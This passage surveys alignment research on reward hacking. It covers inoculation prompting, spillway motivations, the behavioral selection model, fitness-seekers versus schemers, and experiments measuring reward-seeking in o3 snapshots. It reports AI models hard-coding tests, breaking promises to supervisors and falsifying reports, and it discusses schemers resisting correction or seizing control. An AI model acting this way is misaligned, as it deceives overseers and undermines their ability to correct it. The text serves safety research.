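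This works even for behavior that no prompt can bring out. In one test, the training answers were in French, encoded with a cipher that the model could not use on request. Inoculation prompting did not stop the model from learning the cipher. With adapters, the model learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher, although it never saw unencoded French in training. The basic adapter method also produced fewer and weaker accidental triggers than inoculation prompting. But it retained less of the wanted traits, and versions that retained more of them suppressed the bad traits less. Adapters did better on average across nine test settings, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

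In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) stop applying the inoculation prompt to every example. Their method, stratified inoculation prompting, needs a small set of examples known to be clean, which was 5% of the data in the main experiments. They repeat the clean examples to fill a quarter of the training run and pair them with varied prompts that don't ask for bad behavior. All other examples get the inoculation prompt. The clean examples directly train the model to show the wanted trait without the unwanted one in many contexts.

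In all six of their settings, less of the unwanted behavior leaked into responses to prompts that didn't ask for it, and on average the models kept more of the wanted trait. Emergent misalignment was also lower than with ordinary inoculation in all three settings that involved harmful advice. Leakage stayed above the level reached by training on a full set of clean examples, but developers usually lack such a set. Labeling a bad example as clean can be harmful because it teaches the model to misbehave under ordinary prompts, while accidentally inoculating a clean example does little harm.

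Dymkiewicz and colleagues also tried to make the inoculation prompt less likely to trigger bad behavior. Replacing some of the bad answers under that prompt with clean ones reduced the misbehavior it triggered roughly in proportion. Another version ties the behavior to a password, which a company could strip from users' requests before they reach the model. An invented word does not seem to be enough by itself to contain the behavior. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers gave the bad behavior its own special token, but ordinary phrases such as "quarantine mode" could still trigger it.

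### Spillway motivations

All these methods try to stop a model from generalizing bad behavior. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposed a fallback for cases where reward hacking changes a model's motivations anyway. Anders Cairns Woodruff was the main writer, Mallen contributed extensive ideas, editing and oversight, and Arjun Khandelwal helped develop the proposal.

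A spillway motivation is meant to safely channel the pressure that flawed rewards put on a model, as a dam's spillway does with excess water. Before reinforcement learning, developers would teach the model to want a high score on its current task. When the model then reward hacks, training should strengthen this fairly harmless desire rather than something worse, such as a drive for long-term power.

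Once the model is in use, developers would tell it that it will get the maximum score whatever it does. It should then have no reason to cheat, and should instead act on its other motivations, which developers hope are good. This idea builds on Mallen's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (March 2026), which argues for giving AIs the unintended things they want when these take few resources to provide. Mallen notes that satisfied AIs might try less hard, and that the approach would not keep AIs safe once they were vastly more powerful than humanity.

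Inoculation prompting relies on an instruction continuing to influence the model throughout training. Redwood Research points out that if the instruction always recommends hacking, the model may learn to ignore it and hack regardless. Spillway design instead changes, before reinforcement learning begins, what the model associates with reward hacking. Developers could use both methods. Redwood thinks Anthropic probably used inoculation prompting on Claude Opus 4.6, which still hacked on impossible tasks.

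The biggest uncertainty is whether the model would keep its good motivations. Wanting a high score is enough to do well in training, so that desire could replace the model's other motivations, leaving little to guide it once the desire is satisfied. Some hacks may also be reflexes that would continue even if the model were promised a full score. Teaching a model that score-seeking is acceptable could make it hack earlier and more often, and a model with a single goal might be better at scheming than one with a collection of habits.

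The first experiments appeared a few days later in *Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"*, whose authors include Khandelwal and Mallen. They gave Llama 3.3 70B programming problems in which one test was wrong, so only a hack could earn the reward. They first trained the spillway model on synthetic documents about "PRISM-4", a fictional AI with the desired motivation. Then, in a step they call a warm-start, they trained it on 200 problems in which PRISM-4 reasons about its unsatisfied wish for a score and decides to hack. In the prompt, they described the model as unsatisfied during reinforcement learning and promised it a full score at test time.

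| Training method | Reward hacking at test time |
|---|---|
| Spillway with warm-start | About 10% |
| Spillway without warm-start | About 100% |
| Best general inoculation prompt | About 50% |
| Inoculation prompt naming the exact hack | About 0% |

The comparison with the general prompt is unfair, as the post acknowledges, because the inoculated models had no preparatory training. The warm-start examples also used the same kind of hack the model later encountered in reinforcement learning. Developers who know the hack in advance could name it in an inoculation prompt, which worked better here, or try to filter it out. The warm-start may also have helped because the model already hacked about 40% of the time when reinforcement learning began, so it had less left to learn.

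The model hadn't fully adopted the intended motivation either. When told it was unsatisfied, it hacked even simple problems with correct tests, where an honest solution would have earned the same score. Because every training problem was flawed, the experiment couldn't show whether a satisfied model keeps the useful skills it learns in training.

Commenters on the post raised the conditionalization problem again. The prompts differed between training and testing, so the model may have stopped hacking because the wording changed rather than because the promise satisfied it. They suggested repeating the experiment with two unrelated prompts and with a test prompt that differs from the training prompt by only a few words.

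## Predicting what training makes an AI want, and what to do about it (2025–2026)

Inoculation prompting and spillway motivations both depend on a guess about which motivation gets stronger when training rewards a hack. In December 2025, Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, described a general way to make such guesses in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. Mallen calls the post, which grew out of a causal diagram that Shlegeris drew, mostly a repackaging of existing ideas.

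### How training selects motivations

The behavioral selection model treats an AI's decisions as produced by many "cognitive patterns", computations in the network that affect what it does. A pattern's influence is the difference it makes to the AI's actions. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns behind highly rewarded actions, so a pattern can gain influence through the behavior it causes. A motivation is a pattern that favors whatever actions the AI expects to lead to some result. Even a tendency to close every open bracket in a piece of code counts as a motivation, since no long-term plan is required.

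The main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a second AI that rates its work. To predict whether a motivation will gain influence, one asks what a competent AI with that motivation would do and whether those actions would raise its reward. Suppose an AI wants a high number in the log file that records its rewards. This motivation gains influence if the AI gets the number by passing tests, because that also raises its real reward, but not if it just edits the log file.

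Three kinds of motivation do best under this analysis.

| Motivation | What the AI is after | Likely behavior in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | Influence in deployment, or a close cause of it, such as reward | Probably keeps doing whatever seems to earn reward or selection |
| Scheming | Something that influence would later make possible, such as long-term power | Tries to gain power |
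| A "kludge" of narrower motivations | Several aims that together earn full reward, such as passing faulty tests and flattering users | Depends on the mixture, and may resemble behavior in training |

An AI that does what its developers intend usually earns a bit less, because it gives up the reward available from faulty tests and gullible raters. An illustration with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose an intended motivation starts with 90% of the influence over a model's behavior and earns a reward of 0.8 per round of training, while a reward-seeking one starts with 10% and earns 1.0. If influence grows in proportion to reward, each round multiplies the ratio of the second to the first by 1.0/0.8, or 1.25. After ten rounds the ratio is

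(0.1 / 0.9) × 1.25¹⁰ ≈ 1.03

so the reward-seeking motivation leads with about 51% of the influence. After 20 rounds it has about 91%. But if both earn 1.0, the split stays at 90 to 10 however long training lasts, because selection can't separate motivations that earn the same reward.

The outcome then depends on what Mallen calls implicit priors, meaning everything apart from selection that makes a motivation more or less likely. Fitness-seeking and scheming may be simple for a network to represent, since one goal covers every situation. Many different long-term goals would lead an AI to scheme, so counting the possible goals favors scheming. But a schemer has to work out that performing well serves its real goal, a step that a fitness-seeker can skip. A schemer that only ever needs to perform well might also lose its original goal through disuse. Intended motivations could start with an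 advantage if developers make them prominent in the training text. One commenter objected that counting possible goals is not a valid argument without an account of what neural networks tend to learn. For that, the post refers readers to earlier work by Joe Carlsmith.

Mallen doesn't expect powerful AIs to have perfectly fit motivations. He compares the model to Bayesian inference, in which a strong update can still leave an unlikely hypothesis unlikely. Many current models probably finish training without learning some reward hacks that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them. The more selection there is, the further it should override the starting point. In an earlier online comment, Mallen tentatively suggested that a model would exploit most errors in its reward if more than 90% of its training compute went into reinforcement learning on outcomes.

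Developers add another round of selection when they test a model and retrain it if they dislike the results. One possible check is an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer the AI a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker should accept, even if it knows the developers will then try to remove this tendency, but a schemer that wants to be deployed has a reason to refuse. Testing can therefore select for bad motivations that are better at passing tests, as well as for good ones.

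In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen explained why motivations matter even when they produce identical behavior in training. People evolved differing desires for status, children and risk, which lead to very different lives in modern conditions. Similarly, an AI that reward hacks because it wants reward may find new ways of getting it as it becomes more capable, while one that hacks from a collection of narrow habits is less likely to pursue a strategy it has never seen.

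He also conceded that the model leaves out reflection, in which an AI thinks about what it wants and changes its mind, and which he wrote "might be the dominant cause of AI motivations". He expects culture to matter as well once AIs can share memories and work coherently for long periods, much as culture shapes human desires that natural selection alone doesn't explain. The original post had already named two other cases in which the model would be of little use: training in which each step depends heavily on the steps before it, so that an early penalty keeps an AI from ever trying a hack that would be rewarded, and a future in which advanced AIs design their successors' minds in detail. The model therefore seems most useful for AIs of the next few years, as Mallen also presents it.

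### Fitness-seekers and schemers

Earlier discussions of misaligned AI often contrasted schemers with reward-seekers. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen argues that the reasons for expecting reward-seekers apply equally well to some related motivations that carry different risks. The classic reward-seeker wants a high reward for the current episode, which is the set of actions that share a reward. Another possible AI cares only about how strongly training will reinforce its current action. In basic reinforcement learning this depends on the action's return,

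Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where *r* is the reward at each step and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Language models usually get one reward at the end of an episode. In that case Mallen treats the return on every action as equal to the episode's reward, so the two AIs would behave identically in training. The second might still be safer, because it would be close to impossible to take over the world with a single action.

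A deployment influence-seeker wants to be the AI that does the work after release, and will give up reward to become it. It would turn down the bait in an honest test. Mallen considers this the kind of fitness-seeker closest to a schemer, although it typically cares about the current deployment, not the coming decades.

Mallen thinks schemers are generally far more dangerous than fitness-seekers. A schemer's goal may require control of the whole world, while people could give many fitness-seekers what they want without giving up much. Copies of a schemer share a goal and can work together, but a reward-seeker would readily report another copy's misconduct if that earned it a reward. A schemer can also wait years for a good opportunity. Most fitness-seekers have to act during the current task, so developers will probably catch some of them misbehaving early. When a commenter pointed out that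 any of these motivations could turn out well or badly, Mallen replied that even a schemer with good values would worry him, because it would resist correction.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes four ways in which fitness-seekers could lead to disaster. Mallen calls the most immediate one "Potemkin work". An AI that tries to do well only where someone might check will produce safety research that looks better than it is. Research on making AI more capable would suffer less, because researchers can use benchmarks to check quickly whether it worked. Fitness-seeking motivations are also unstable and could become more ambitious during deployment. Because such an AI is so easy to satisfy, outsiders could manipulate it by promising it rewards. Finally, an AI powerful enough to take control might do so just to guarantee its reward.

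Mallen thinks early warning signs don't solve the problem because companies want to use the AI. If they train against each misbehavior they notice, they may end up with an influence-seeker, a schemer or a reward-seeker that has learned to distrust honest tests. He describes a "triple bind" in which a developer can deploy a visibly misaligned model, train away the warning signs or lose the race to competitors.

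Mallen acknowledges that all of this is speculative. The argument about Potemkin work depends least on unusual assumptions, since models already hard-code tests and play down problems in their work. But models could also do poor work on hard-to-check tasks because training never taught them to do those tasks well, and Mallen grants that this would look similar.

### Looking for reward-seeking in real models

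People often confuse reward-seeking with reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes them with two examples. In a well-known experiment, a simple game-playing AI steered a boat in circles to collect points. This was reward hacking, but the AI was not reward-seeking because it had no concept of reward. The second example is a coding model that considers hard-coding the tests and decides against it only because a grader would probably notice. That model is reward-seeking even though it does not reward hack.

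A reward-seeker can behave perfectly well, so watching its behavior is not enough to identify it. A commenter on the December 2025 post suggested rewarding AIs for arbitrary behavior to see whether they would go along. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, took a related approach. They changed the model's beliefs about its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) rather than changing what they rewarded. They cite Mallen and Shlegeris among their sources for the idea of a reward-seeker.

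They took a model and made two copies. They fine-tuned one on invented articles and textbooks according to which graders reward a certain coding style and users prefer the opposite. The other copy got the reverse. If the model wants to please users, each copy should follow what it believes users like, and if it wants reward, each should follow the grader. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of a behavior when the grader favors it) − (rate when the grader opposes it)

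with the other party always preferring the opposite. In some versions the other party was OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The team didn't simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because capable models can recognize such a statement as a test. GPT-5.5 did so and chose the style that users preferred.

They applied the method to several snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken during a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader gap tended to grow during training, although the trend varied between evaluations. When neither party was the grader, the gap changed comparatively little. This suggests that training made the model more responsive to graders in particular rather than to authority in general.

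Another experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but it then could not complete its task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke its promise. Each figure is based on about 300 trials.

| Snapshot of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
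| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot's rate of 87% was close to its rate before any fine-tuning on documents, so the difference came from the belief that graders reward honesty, which reduced the rate to 9%. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports.

The researchers checked the method on models whose tendencies they knew. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a companion post, Højmark and colleagues describe two reward-hacking models that Redwood Research had trained independently. The one based on gpt-oss-120b had an average grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The other, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had absorbed the hacking less deeply. The researchers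 also trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks the method correctly identified which one each model had been trained to please.

This is good evidence that what a model believes about its grader can strongly affect its behavior, and that the effect grew during one important training run. It doesn't show that the released o3, which had safety training, behaved the same way. It also doesn't settle the question that matters most to Mallen, which is whether a model pleases the grader as an end in itself or to protect some other goal. The researchers count both as reward-seeking, so a schemer could also produce a large grader gap.

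The effect may also be limited to certain models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks, but did not find it. One negative result on another model doesn't refute the o3 result, particularly as OpenAI's training run was presumably much larger, but it suggests that this type of reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seekers. Independent researchers can also examine Olmo far more easily than an unreleased snapshot of o3. The post credits the idea of reward-seekers to Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith.

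One commenter on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, argued that everyday behavior is also evidence against pure reward optimizers. In the commenter's view, o3 wants to "solve the task" only in certain coding situations and probably wouldn't seize control of its reward signal if it could. The commenter still thought that reinforcement learning might turn sufficiently capable AIs into fitness-seekers, at least in part. Mallen's position is similar. He describes current misalignment as "somewhat incoherent" and expects much of the risk to come from AIs that are only partly fitness-seeking.

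Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on December 3, 2026, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The seven-person team, which includes Shlegeris but not Mallen, tested the framework on several training setups. It addresses a clear gap in the behavioral selection model, which explains why a motivation might spread but gives no way to calculate how fast. Researchers who could identify the pressure behind a bad trait could change that part of training instead of training against the behavior it produces.

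### Mallen's views on strategy

Mallen would put about 30% of direct work on fitness-seeking into preventing it, through better oversight and methods such as inoculation prompting. But he warns that an AI trained to hack while keeping its other values intact might learn to scheme, since schemers also protect their values during training. He would put about 15% into control, meaning safeguards that work even if an AI is untrustworthy. Another 10% would go to making any remaining fitness-seeking safer, and 10% to honest tests and to cooperating with AIs by satisfying preferences that take few resources to satisfy.

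Mallen compares those preferences to hunger, which isn't a moral motive but causes little trouble in people who have enough to eat. To find out what an AI wants, developers could offer it a choice between a guaranteed reward and a gamble on something it might like better. They would then provide a satisfactory reward on every task unless they caught the AI undermining their control. When Mallen tried a simple version on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of its own, though in one of two runs it chose a donation to charity, which Mallen made.

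Mallen raises the strongest objection himself. If an AI's motivations are 90% reward-seeking and 10% power-seeking, satisfying its desire for reward leaves power-seeking to drive its behavior. If the other 10% is a wish to help, the same policy could make the AI much more useful. Developers therefore need to know what else the AI wants before they try this, and the AI has good reason to hide any dangerous motives. Others might object that a company with a misaligned AI should fix it or pause. Mallen is sympathetic, but points out that people who care about safety may not get to make that decision.

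His second recommendation is that the risk reports companies publish about their models should cover changes in a model's goals after deployment. These reports often rely on tests from before deployment, but an AI that starts out mostly harmless could develop dangerous goals later. In Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, Mallen calls this the most plausible near-term route to an AI that consistently works against its developers. A bad goal might arise in only a few copies, perhaps during unusually ambitious tasks, and then spread through shared code, memory files or tampering with the servers that run the model. Tests could easily miss such rare behavior. A mild precedent is xAI's Grok, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on X.

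Mallen found that Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos discussed this danger reasonably well. Reports on Gemini 3.1, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark did not discuss it. Anthropic argued that Mythos was not good enough at making and secretly carrying out long plans. Mallen largely agreed but expected this argument to stop holding soon as models improved. He also thinks the absence of such problems in a company's previous model is weak reassurance when each model is more capable than the last. He wants Anthropic to treat the spread of misalignment as a separate risk and to include the stability of a model's motivations in its overall assessment.

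He has also criticized how Anthropic runs its training. The company accidentally trained against Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning, or chain of thought, in about 8% of training episodes. This was at least the second independent incident of its kind. When rewards depend on how the reasoning reads, a model can learn to write acceptable reasoning without acquiring better motivations, and developers lose a way of noticing the problem. Mallen wants the company to fix the processes that allowed the mistake, because such mistakes would matter more with more powerful systems.

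Research on eliciting what models know could help here, since fitness-seekers do their worst work where nobody can check it. Mallen suggests rewarding AIs partly for how they reach decisions, as revealed by interpretability tools. He expects this signal to be weak and easy to overfit, but its errors should differ from those of other checks. He has also become more skeptical of an assumption behind his earlier experiments, noting in an online comment that different measures of how hard a question is for humans correlate at only about 0.05 to 0.3. Either human difficulty isn't a very meaningful concept for overseeing AI, or existing datasets don't vary enough in difficulty. Both possibilities make it harder to interpret experiments that train models on easy questions and test them on hard ones, including those with the quirky models.

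Finally, Mallen hopes that AI itself can help persuade people to slow down. In another comment, he described a stage at which AIs are more capable than today's but still controllable, and could produce convincing evidence that racing to superintelligence is dangerous. He thinks most people don't much believe in these dangers and would act more cautiously if they did. The visible misbehavior of early fitness-seekers might supply some of that evidence and justify a pause or more expensive safety work. But he worries that the misbehavior may never look incriminating enough, because people could get used to misalignment that worsens gradually. Even a company that accepts the evidence may keep going if it believes it will build the technology more safely than its rivals.
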